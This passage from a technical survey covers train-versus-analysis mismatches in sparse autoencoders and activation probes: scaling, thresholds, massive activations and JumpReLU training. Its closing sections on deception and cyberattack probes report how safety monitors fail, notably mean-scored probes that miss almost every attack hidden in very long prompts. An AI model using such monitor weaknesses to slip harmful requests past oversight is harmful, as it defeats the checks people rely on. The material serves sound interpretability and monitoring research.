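Reconstruction error may not reveal that scaling is missing. If the analyst skips scaling on both the input and the output, the latent with a dot product of 20 contributes 19.6 instead of 17.5. Strong latents keep roughly the right values, so the reconstruction can look plausible even though L0 is far too high. The mistake is easier to notice if the analyst skips scaling on the input but still divides the output by S, because the same latent then contributes 122.5.

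With an unconverted threshold, every latent that should be active has the right value, and the only error is that some weak latents are active when they should be zero. An analyst looking at the strongest examples for each latent would not notice this error.

According to its changelog, as reproduced by Safety CLI, SAELens now saves the estimated scaling factor with training checkpoints and deletes it once someone folds it into the weights. This helps users avoid omitting the factor or applying it twice. Applying per-token normalization twice is harmless, since normalizing a vector that already has mean 0 and length 1 leaves it unchanged.

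An unexpected L0 is a reason to check the scale, but it doesn't prove a mistake. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tested six Llama Scope SAEs with their released weights on Wikipedia text in 128-token pieces, and found 29 to 35 active latents per token, compared with 50 in training. A scale that was too small would lower L0 like this, but so might the different text and shorter contexts. In the test by He and colleagues, L0 rose on long documents, which fits the idea that shorter contexts lower it.

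A fixed factor can also become unsuitable when the model changes. If fine-tuning makes a model's activations 25% longer, the folded SAE from the example behaves as though its cut-off had dropped from 7.5 to 6, so more latents turn on even though the code is correct.

### When the ranking survives a wrong scale

In an SAE without biases, a wrong scale leaves the ranking of the latents unchanged, but it can change which of them pass a threshold. Suppose the four dot products are again 60, 20, 5 and 2, and the input is multiplied by c. TopK with k = 2 keeps the latents at 60 and 20 for any positive c. A threshold of 5 keeps those two latents when c = 1, only the first when c = 0.16, and all four when c = 6.25. BatchTopK behaves like TopK if c is the same for every token in the batch.

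A TopK SAE can still select the right latents for a token when its input is wrongly scaled by a factor c, but their values are wrong by the same factor. If a threshold replaces TopK, as in Llama Scope, wrong scaling can also change which latents are selected.

Most SAEs have some kind of bias. The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues has no encoder bias, but it subtracts a learned vector b from the input before multiplying by W_enc. Because b doesn't scale with the input, changing the input's scale can change which latents rank highest. Suppose the encoder weights of two latents have dot products of 10 and 9 with the input x, and of 3 and 1 with b. Their scores are 7 and 8, so the second latent ranks higher. If x is three times too large, the scores become 27 and 26, and the first ranks higher.

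### When the training constant is unknown

Folding can complicate later training. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, was trained on activations divided by a constant so that their average squared length was 1. The released weights have this constant folded in, and users don't know its value. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to undo the folding to fine-tune these SAEs. It estimated a new constant for each layer from its own training texts, rescaled the weights, fine-tuned them, and folded the constant back in.

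An inaccurate estimate of the scaling constant doesn't create a mismatch here, provided that unfolding and refolding use the same constant and rescale the thresholds to match, because the two steps then cancel exactly. The estimate affects only the effective strength of the learning rate and sparsity penalty during fine-tuning.

The constant is easy to misestimate because a few tokens can have enormous activations. Suppose 127 tokens have length 400 and one has length 40,000. The one long token raises the average length from 400 to 709, which lowers S in the Llama Scope formula from 0.16 to 0.09. It raises the square root of the average squared length, which corresponds to Gemma Scope's C, from 400 to 3,558. An analyst who re-estimates a missing factor should therefore use the same tokens as the original training did. Thresholds also depend on the length to which activations are scaled. If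 all raw lengths are 400, a threshold of 5 on raw activations becomes 0.8 when the scaled length is √4,096 and 0.0125 when it is 1.

### D-Scope's comparison of input treatments

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five input treatments on two image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They trained 150 SAEs, one for each combination of generator, treatment, layer (five per generator) and activation rule (three). Each SAE had 18,432 latents and took vectors of 1,152 entries.

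The treatments were no change, two kinds of centering, LayerNorm and RMS scaling. Centering here left the inputs alone. It only started the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from its input, at the mean or the geometric median of the activations, and training could then move it. RMS scaling divided all activations by one number. LayerNorm worked token by token:

x = √D (h − h̄) / std(h)

where h is the original vector, h̄ is the mean of its entries and std(h) is their standard deviation.

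The table gives the share of latents active during the last 256,000 training tokens, for the middle layer of SANA-Sprint.

| Treatment | ReLU with a penalty | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 78.2% | 12.3% |
| Mean as starting bias | 85.7% | 99.8% | 24.0% |
| Geometric median as starting bias | 84.5% | 99.8% | 22.2% |
| LayerNorm | 17.3% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| RMS scaling | 18.8% | 55.0% | 10.9% |

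In every matched comparison across both generators, centering raised the share of latents used. A likely reason is that, without centering, the average activation adds a fixed amount to each latent's score, so the same latents rank highest on token after token. The problem was hard to detect from reconstruction scores. At layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, a TopK SAE without centering explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its latents.

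RMS scaling changes only the units, and folding could undo it exactly, yet TopK dropped from 78.2% to 55.0% with it. The scaling factor evidently affects which dictionary the SAE learns. Xu and colleagues trained each SAE with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Each SAE used the same scaling in training and evaluation, so these results all concern the choice of scaling.

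Xu and colleagues report explained variance both for the SAE's own inputs and for the original activations, but they mark the second score as unavailable for LayerNorm. That score is harder to compute because converting a LayerNorm reconstruction back requires each token's mean and standard deviation, which the SAE's output doesn't contain. With RMS scaling, the error and the total variance change by the same factor, so the score is identical in both spaces. With LayerNorm, converting back weights each token's error differently, so the two scores can differ. In the middle layer of SANA-Sprint, the TopK SAE scored 0.9643 on its own inputs with LayerNorm and 0.9635 without it, but this doesn't mean that LayerNorm gave a better reconstruction of the model's original activations.

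Training and use do differ when they steer the generator by adding a decoder direction to its activations. For SAEs trained with LayerNorm, they subtract the mean of the direction's entries but don't invert the normalization. Inverting it would make the added vector longer on tokens with a large standard deviation, whereas their method adds a vector of the same length to every selected token. The effect seems small. With the better of their two ways of choosing a direction, LayerNorm SAEs beat SAEs trained on untreated inputs in two of six comparisons on the two generators, and the gaps were modest. In a separate experiment on suppressing artistic styles, they did restore each token's original mean and scale.

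### Tokens left out of training

Training and analysis can also differ in which activations the SAE receives. He et al. exclude the activations of beginning- and end-of-text tokens from training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes the beginning-of-text token and any activation more than ten times a reference length. An analyst who runs a whole prompt through such an SAE gives it kinds of vectors it was not trained to reconstruct. If the SAE uses a threshold to decide which latents activate, a vector 100 times the usual length can activate a huge number of them, because each needs only a hundredth of its usual alignment with the input.

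Delisle and Tan measured the damage with TopK SAEs that keep 64 latents. They trained some on all tokens and others only on tokens up to ten times the median length, then ran both on all tokens. The table gives the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. It also includes results for per-token normalization with the removed statistics restored afterwards.

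| Model | Trained on all tokens | Per-token normalization | Long tokens left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.114 | 4.129 | 5.320 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.196 | 3.201 | 3.504 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.505 | 2.656 | 2.866 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.042 | 3.038 | 3.769 |

The first two columns differ in the choice of scaling, and the gaps between them are small except on Qwen. The last column shows a real mismatch, and its results are worse on every model. On GPT-2, the normalized reconstruction error rose from 0.004 to 3.5, far worse than always predicting the mean. When Delisle and Tan evaluated only tokens below the length limit, the kind these SAEs had trained on, leaving out long tokens in training gave slightly lower error on three models and higher error on Qwen. The remedy is to leave the original activation in place at the excluded positions and to omit those positions from L0 and error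 figures.

Averaging error over all tokens gave misleading results for the released Qwen Scope SAEs. Their developers filtered out extremely long activations but didn't state the limit. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, an SAE with k = 50 had a normalized error of 1.02 on all tokens and 0.24 after Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% with the longest activations. At layer 18, the same filtering raised the error from 0.23 to 0.33. Including the unsuitable tokens had made the SAE look better there because normalized error divides by the total variation, which those tokens greatly inflate. Limits of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length removed the same tokens at layers 7 and 18, so the exact choice hardly matters at those layers. At layer 30, a limit of 20 times the median removed nothing.

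Excluding the opening marker's activation has a different effect from deleting the marker from the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the activations, but only 3% when the first position is excluded. If the marker is deleted from the text, that direction still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first position, because other tokens now have extreme activations. An analyst who deletes the marker to match a training set that left out its activation would therefore make the mismatch worse. Keeping the marker in the text and ignoring its activation avoids this. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, deleting the marker reduces the leading direction's share from 77% to 9%.

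### Massive activations and the bypass

These extreme vectors are known as massive activations. They occur at a few positions and have unusually large values in a few entries. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction in which a model's activations vary most. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Multiplying all activations by the same factor does not change this share.

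If w₁ is PC1's share, the normalized error splits into two parts:

E_total = w₁ E_PC1 + (1 − w₁) E_content

where E_content is the error outside PC1. Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so E_content was close to E_total/(1 − w₁). On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall while missing 33% of the variance outside PC1. The choice of space for the measurement matters just as much. For the GPT-2 SAEs of Gao and colleagues, content error was 10.9 times the total error in the original activations, but only 1.03 times in the normalized space where those SAEs operate.

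Massive activations also distort which latents look important. Several latents can reconstruct PC1 together if their components outside PC1 cancel out. For example, if PC1 is (1, 0), the vector (160, 0) equals 100 × (0.8, 0.6) plus 100 × (0.8, −0.6). Removing the first latent leaves (80, −60), which has a false component of −60 outside PC1. The language model's loss rises, so the latent appears important, although another training run may split PC1 between different latents. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm had no close match in an SAE trained from another random seed.

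Delisle and Tan propose bypassing PC1. They subtract the mean activation, remove the PC1 component, and train the SAE on the remainder. At analysis time, they prepare the input the same way, run the SAE, and add the component and the mean back to its output. The last step is essential because the model relies on PC1. Fixing that component at its average raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

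In the seven models where the problem occurred, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell in every model tested, by 33.9% on Qwen and by less than 5% on the others. On Qwen, 99.4% of the gain remained when the SAE was given one fewer latent to offset the extra number the bypass carries per token, so that number doesn't explain the gain.

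The benefit comes from choosing a better training input. The SAE receives the same kind of input at analysis, and adding PC1 back compensates for its removal. Feeding ordinary activations to an SAE trained this way would create a mismatch between training and analysis. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding latents that align with PC1 from the importance ranking. This needs no retraining, and 77.5% to 96% of the remaining top 50 latents recurred in other runs.

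### Loading options and numerical precision

The software that loads a language model can change the model's activations without changing its predictions. TransformerLens, a library widely used with SAELens, has an option, center_writing_weights, that adjusts the weights so that the entries of each activation vector average zero. Models with layer normalization subtract that average anyway, so their output stays the same. Decode Research says it is often best to turn the option off when training an SAE, in which case the analyst also has to load the model with it off.

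Suppose an activation is (5, 3, 1). The option subtracts the average, 3, to give (2, 0, −2). A latent with encoder weights (1, 0, 0) scores 5 on the original and 2 on the centered version, so only the original passes a threshold of 3. A latent with weights (1, 0, −1) scores 4 on both because its weights sum to zero. The SAEs of Gao and colleagues aren't affected, since their preprocessing subtracts the average anyway.

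Numerical precision varies between projects too. He and colleagues used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, for all activations and computations, citing evidence from Gemma Scope that 32-bit activations perform similarly. Decode Research reports that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16 but isn't sure why. Delisle and Tan ran the language models in 16-bit formats but trained their SAEs in 32-bit.

Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so a score of 5.01 rounds to 5 and fails a threshold of 5 that it would pass in 32-bit arithmetic. This rounding affects only latents with scores very close to the threshold, so it should matter much less than a wrong scaling factor.

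## JumpReLU: learning thresholds under the rule used at analysis

Even with correct scaling and a good estimate of θ, a BatchTopK SAE ranks scores in training but applies a threshold afterwards. JumpReLU training removes this difference by learning a threshold for each latent along with the weights, so the analyst runs the same computation that was used in training. The difficulty is training the thresholds.

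### Why a threshold gets no ordinary gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for a threshold. Suppose a latent scores 0.4, 1.3 and 2.1 on three tokens and its threshold is 1.0. Raising the threshold to 1.01 doesn't switch the latent off on any token, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. When the threshold reaches 1.3, the latent switches off on the second token and the loss jumps. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so it gives no direction in which to move the threshold.

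Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L0

where λ is the price of one active latent. This penalty doesn't depend on how large a latent's value is, so it doesn't shrink the values as the older penalty on their sum does. But L0 changes only in whole steps, so it gives the threshold no gradient either.

Their solution starts from the average loss over all text, which does change smoothly. A slight rise in θ_i switches latent i off on the small share of tokens where its score was just above the old threshold. The gradient of the average loss is

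(B_i − λ) · p_i(θ_i)

Here p_i(θ_i) is the density of the latent's scores at the threshold, or how common such scores are. B_i is the latent's average reduction in squared error on tokens where its score equals θ_i. If its decoder direction d has length 1 and the other latents leave an error r, the reduction on one token is 2θ_i(d · r) − θ_i², by the same calculation as for an extra latent under TopK. Training raises the threshold when B_i is below λ and lowers it when B_i is above, so the threshold settles where the latent's weakest activations reduce the squared error by an average of λ, the penalty for each active latent.

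Latents therefore end up with different thresholds. With λ = 1, if a borderline score equals the amount missing from the reconstruction along the latent's direction, so that d · r = θ, turning the latent on reduces the squared error by θ² and the threshold settles at 1. If overlap with other directions inflates the scores, so that only 0.6 of a borderline score is missing and d · r = 0.6θ, the reduction is 0.2θ² and the threshold settles at about 2.24.

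### Estimating the gradient within a bandwidth

A straight-through estimator computes the reconstruction and loss as usual in the forward pass, but substitutes a usable derivative when computing gradients in the backward pass. For JumpReLU, the substitute derivatives with respect to θ are nonzero only when the score lies within ε/2 of θ, where ε is the bandwidth. Within that window, the derivative is −1/ε for the on-off switch and −θ/ε for the latent's value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the gradient above.

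For example, let θ = 1, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. In a batch of ten tokens, two have scores between 0.9 and 1.1, at 0.95 and 1.05. On both, the other latents leave 0.6 missing along this latent's direction. Each token in the window contributes 2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ:

- At 0.95 the latent is off and the full 0.6 is missing, so the contribution is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.
- At 1.05 the latent is on and overshoots by 0.45, so the contribution is −0.9 − 0.5 = −1.4.

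Dividing the sum, −0.7, by 10 × 0.2 gives an estimated gradient of −0.35. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 raises θ to 1.07, which switches the latent off on the second token. The other eight tokens don't affect θ.

The approximation affects only the gradient. The forward pass always uses the exact threshold, so the error and L0 measured during training are those of the function the analyst later runs. The bandwidth is used only during training. A bad choice of bandwidth can produce poor thresholds, but this makes the SAE worse in both training and analysis.

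Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that too large a bandwidth gives steady but biased estimates, and the SAE is sparse but reconstructs less well than it could. If the bandwidth is too small, so few scores fall in the window that the estimates are very noisy, the thresholds fail to train, and the SAE doesn't become sparse. They use a bandwidth of 0.001, with inputs scaled to an average squared length of 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried smoother windows in place of the rectangular one and found little difference.

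### Google DeepMind's recipe and Anthropic's

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations as well as TopK SAEs or slightly better, and five human raters found their latents about equally interpretable. JumpReLU also needs less compute per training step because it avoids TopK's sorting. The team didn't compare JumpReLU with BatchTopK.

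Researchers with smaller budgets have found this recipe hard to use. One practitioner reported that L0 barely fell during the first billion tokens, whatever the penalty, and that a good SAE took about two billion. The final L0 can also be far from what the researcher expected. *WriteSAE* (2026) trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on part of a small Qwen model's internal state. Its BatchTopK version had an L0 of 32 by design, while its JumpReLU version ended at about 1,142, more than half the dictionary. A larger λ might have lowered L0, but finding the right λ takes repeated training runs.

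One remedy is to penalize the distance from a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the penalty with

λ (L0 / L0_target − 1)²

and their SAEs finished close to the target. The formula applies to a single token, so it also discourages variation between tokens. With a target of 100, two tokens with 40 and 160 active latents have the right average, yet each incurs a penalty of 0.36λ. Applying the formula to the batch's average L0 would leave this variation unpenalized.

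In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe a later Anthropic recipe that keeps the JumpReLU forward pass but changes much of the training.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | number of active latents | tanh of each latent's contribution |
| Estimator sends gradients to | thresholds only | all parameters |
| Penalty on latents that don't fire | none | small |
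| Penalty reaches full strength | after 10,000 steps | at the end of training |
| Scale of inputs | average squared length of 1 | average length of √D |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |

The tanh penalty adds up tanh(4v) over all latents, where v is a latent's value times the length of its decoder direction. Each latent's penalty is 0.38 at v = 0.1, 0.96 at v = 0.5, and almost exactly 1 above v = 1. For strong latents, the penalty therefore acts like a count and hardly shrinks their values. For weak latents, it has a slope, which trains the encoder to lower scores that don't improve reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. DeepMind's L0 penalty gives the encoder no such gradient. The encoder's weights are trained only on reconstruction, and only the thresholds control sparsity.

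The pre-activation loss is meant to reduce the number of dead latents, which are latents that never fire. When a latent's score is below its threshold, the loss adds a small penalty proportional to the shortfall, which pushes the score up. Conerly and colleagues found this extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. They hadn't tested every choice separately, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments presented at a lab meeting.

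The two bandwidths are on different input scales. For a model with 4,096 entries per activation vector, input vectors are roughly 64 times longer in Anthropic's set-up, so DeepMind's 0.001 corresponds to 0.064 there. Anthropic's bandwidth is still about 31 times as wide, and many more tokens affect each threshold at each step. This may be part of why Anthropic's recipe needs less data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 1 billion tokens each, and it also worked on their small artificial datasets.

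Conerly and colleagues let decoder directions vary in length during training. Afterwards, they rescale each direction to length 1 and multiply the corresponding encoder weights and bias by the old length. The thresholds need the same multiplication to keep the same latents active, but their list of conversions omits them.

### Gemma Scope and the releases of 2025 and 2026

Gemma Scope is the largest early release of JumpReLU SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three positions in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in selected layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The smallest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million latents on 16 billion. The project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

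*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept JumpReLU, with a threshold for each latent, for the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind announced the release on 19 December (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Training now uses a squared penalty to keep L0 near a target, with targets from 10 to 150. A second penalty applies to latents that fire too often. An aggressive version removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Earlier JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had such latents.

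Newer releases for Alibaba's Qwen models differ in their choice of rule:

- *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from May, covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which used its SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, they are TopK SAEs with a fixed k.
- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose JumpReLU for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in June. They used a bandwidth of 0.001 and target L0s of 80 and 160, and promised the weights for the following months.
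- The Qwen3-8B SAE from July, mentioned earlier, uses BatchTopK.

Researchers still change the rule after training, as in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026). An analyst therefore can't infer the training rule from a release's date and has to look it up.

The text can also differ between training and analysis, even when the rule is the same. For instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues continued training their SAEs on chats that included the models' own replies. He, Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on educational web pages. Someone who uses these web-trained SAEs to study chats applies the correct thresholds to text unlike the training text, and L0 may differ from its training value.

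### One threshold or one for each latent

Learning thresholds also allows each latent to have a different one. Two latents with different score ranges show why this could matter.

| | Scores without the feature | Scores with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | up to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Latent B | up to 4 | 6 to 8 |

Thresholds of 1.5 for A and 5 for B separate the two cases perfectly, but no shared threshold can. At 3.5, for instance, A never fires, even when its feature is present, and B sometimes fires when its feature is absent.

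A BatchTopK SAE can partly make up for this through its encoder biases. With a shared threshold of 1.5, lowering B's bias by 3.5 makes B fire on the right tokens but also makes each of B's values 3.5 too low. ReLU SAEs have the same drawback. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that encoder biases varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs, which fits this explanation.

They trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at many values of L0. The JumpReLU thresholds were much lower and rose with L0, whereas BatchTopK thresholds fall. The JumpReLU thresholds could rise while more latents fired because the encoder biases rose too. A latent fires when w · x exceeds θ − b, where θ is the threshold and b is the bias. With a threshold of 0.5 and a bias of −1, it needs a dot product above 1.5. If the threshold rises to 0.7 and the bias to −0.2, a dot product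 above 0.9 is enough. A high threshold therefore doesn't by itself mean that an SAE is sparse.

The JumpReLU thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well 16 latents could predict labelled properties. Both kinds of SAE did poorly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better than the other design at high L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have only indirect evidence that a shared threshold is the cause. They measured how strongly training inputs project onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. Directions that blend several features should give larger projections, positive and negative, on arbitrary inputs. The projections were widely spread at an L0 of 10 and of 2,000, and narrowly at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but a large group had high values. They suspect that some latents had become purer while others had become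 blends, because L0 was too low for some and too high for others.

They didn't test this directly, and their JumpReLU SAEs differed from the BatchTopK ones in more than the thresholds. They trained the JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's recipe, which has its own sparsity penalty and sends the estimator's gradients to all parameters. Training JumpReLU SAEs with a single learned threshold for all latents would show how much of the advantage comes from individual thresholds.

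### The case for BatchTopK

BatchTopK lets a researcher choose L0 before training, without tuning λ or a bandwidth. This makes SAEs easier to compare at equal sparsity, and a short training run is less likely to fail. BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU in the 2024 tests by Bussmann and colleagues, although its advantage in downstream loss was less consistent.

Switching to a threshold after training does little harm, and in Elimadi's measurements it slightly lowered the error. The best evidence for using a separate threshold for each latent comes from SAEs with L0 values well above 200, and most published SAEs have fewer active latents. For an SAE with an L0 of 50 or 100, avoiding a change of rule is a weak reason to prefer JumpReLU.

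A target L0 makes JumpReLU more convenient, but it still needs a bandwidth and a penalty strength. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trains both designs for L0s of 80 and 160 on 500 million tokens, far fewer than DeepMind used. For its JumpReLU SAEs, it fixes the bandwidth at 0.001 and the penalty strength at 1.

### A dictionary trained at the wrong L0

A JumpReLU SAE can run exactly as it did in training and still have the wrong latents if its L0 is too high or too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate the effect of L0 by training BatchTopK SAEs at three values of L0 on the artificial data described earlier, whose true L0 is 11. At 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At 18, some latents blended features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was degraded, and those for the most frequent features were especially poor.

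A two-feature example shows why a low L0 does so much damage. Suppose 40% of inputs have only the first feature (1, 0), 40% have both (1, 1), and the remaining 20% have neither (0, 0). The SAE can use only one latent per input.

| Direction of the latent | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true feature | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.83, 0.55), a blend | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

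The blend has less than half the error, so training leads to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for features with orthogonal directions and a TopK SAE. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use, a small move from the true directions towards a blend lowers the average error. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct solution drifted away from it when trained at an L0 of 1.8. Each latent picked up positive components of features that tended to occur with its own feature, and negative components of features that tended not to.

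Whether L0 falls or rises during training also matters. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. JumpReLU recipes take the safer approach of starting with a high L0 and lowering it. DeepMind's thresholds start near zero, and Anthropic's SAEs start with about 10,000 latents active on each input.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that with JumpReLU, L0 tended to stay near 11 over a wide range of penalties. This may make a wrong L0 less likely, though still possible. Training to a target L0 removes this benefit because it fixes L0 in advance.

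Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the L0 at which decoder directions overlap least, since latents that mix in the same feature point in similar directions. They also check how well the latents predict labelled properties. They estimate an L0 of 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, while most of the open SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. They tested only a few layers of small models, and they think the overlap measure is better at detecting an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the exact value.

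Changing the threshold after training can't repair blended latents, because it changes which directions the SAE uses on a token, not the directions themselves. Sometimes a deliberate mismatch between training and analysis gives better features than a match. On the artificial data, an SAE trained with 11 active latents and limited to 5 at analysis would still have the true directions, though its error would be higher than that of the SAE trained and run with 5, whose latents are blends.

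## Probes scored differently from how they were trained

Developers also sometimes change a probe's scoring rule on purpose. They may train the probe on averages over short texts, then need it to find one harmful sentence in a prompt of thousands of tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt would obscure that sentence, so they use the highest token score instead. They may also, often unintentionally, reuse a decision threshold on new data or run the probe on activations with a different scale.

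### Combining token scores

Labels usually apply to whole texts, so before training, the developer has to choose how to turn token scores into one score per text to compare with the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which score every token and average the scores. Other probes use only the last token's activation, because the model computes it after processing all the earlier text.

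The table shows five rules applied to the same kind of evidence. In the first two columns, one token scores 4 and all the others score 0. In the last column, ten adjacent tokens score 4.

| Aggregation rule | 1 token in 100 | 1 token in 1,000 | 10 tokens in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Softmax weighting | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.79 |
| Highest mean of any 10 adjacent tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
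| Highest moving average | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Softmax weighting averages the token scores, giving a token with score s a weight proportional to exp(s/φ), here with φ = 5. The moving average starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new token's score. A slower moving average gives single tokens less influence. For example, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) smooths token scores at inference with a weight of 0.1 on each new token, so a single score of 4 among zeros would become 0.4.

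The mean score falls when the same evidence appears in a longer text. The maximum doesn't fall, but it can't distinguish one suspicious token from ten in a row. The window and the moving average are compromises that respond to short passages and partly discount isolated tokens.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B, each used in both training and scoring. The probes were trained on synthetic texts to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, then tested on real medical notes, chats and other outside data. Averaging, softmax weighting and attention did best. An attention probe learns one vector that scores the tokens and another that sets how much each token counts. Using only the last token did consistently poorly. The maximum did well on one set of medical dialogues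 but worse elsewhere, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it rather than on a few words.

The choice of tokens to average may matter less than the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes with different combinations of settings. The choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in performance, while the system prompts used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6%. The token choices were different parts of the same response, such as its first ten tokens, so the result doesn't cover a switch from a mean to a maximum.

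A probe's result can also depend on whether activation vectors are combined before or after scoring. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) combines them first for all its probes except attention probes. The order makes no difference when a linear probe uses a mean, because the score of the average vector equals the average of the scores, but it can when the probe uses a maximum. For example, if the probe's weights are (1, 1) and two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), each token scores 3, so the highest score is 3. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives (3, 3), which scores 6 although no token has that activation. A developer who trains on combined vectors and then scores single tokens has therefore changed the probe's input as well as its aggregation rule.

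### Length and false alarms

A maximum exceeds the threshold if any token does. If each harmless token has a probability p of exceeding it, and the tokens are independent, the false-alarm rate for a text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1%, this rate is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. Keeping the rate at 1% for texts of 1,000 tokens requires a p of about 0.001%, and texts ten times as long require a p ten times smaller. Real token scores are not independent, so the rate usually grows more slowly with length. If tokens came in blocks of ten with identical scores, a text of 1,000 tokens would have the same rate as one of 100 independent tokens.

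Averaging token scores reduces the effect of random variation, whereas taking their maximum increases it. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a threshold of 0.3 produces very few false alarms. The maximum of the same 100 scores is typically about 2.5, so a probe that uses the maximum with the same threshold will flag almost every text. Developers therefore always need a new threshold when they change the aggregation rule, and if they use the maximum, they have to set the threshold on texts about as long as those the probe will score.

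### The Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested several such switches on their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts placed a request inside whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Rule in training | Rule in scoring | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long | False alarms, short |
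|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Mean | Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.88% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| Attention in windows | Attention in windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Attention in windows | Maximum | 1.73% | 1.85% | 0.5% |

The moving-average probe, which Kramár and colleagues credit to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, is an ordinary mean-trained probe scored by a new rule. In the "maximum" rows, the score is the sum of each attention head's highest token value. In the window rows, attention weights the tokens within each ten-token window, and the highest window score is used.

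The first probe missed almost every long attack, even though it used the same rule in training and scoring. The text was longer in scoring, and a short request barely changes a mean over 900,000 tokens. Switching to the moving average fixed this but caused more false alarms, which rose from 8.2% to 75.4% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

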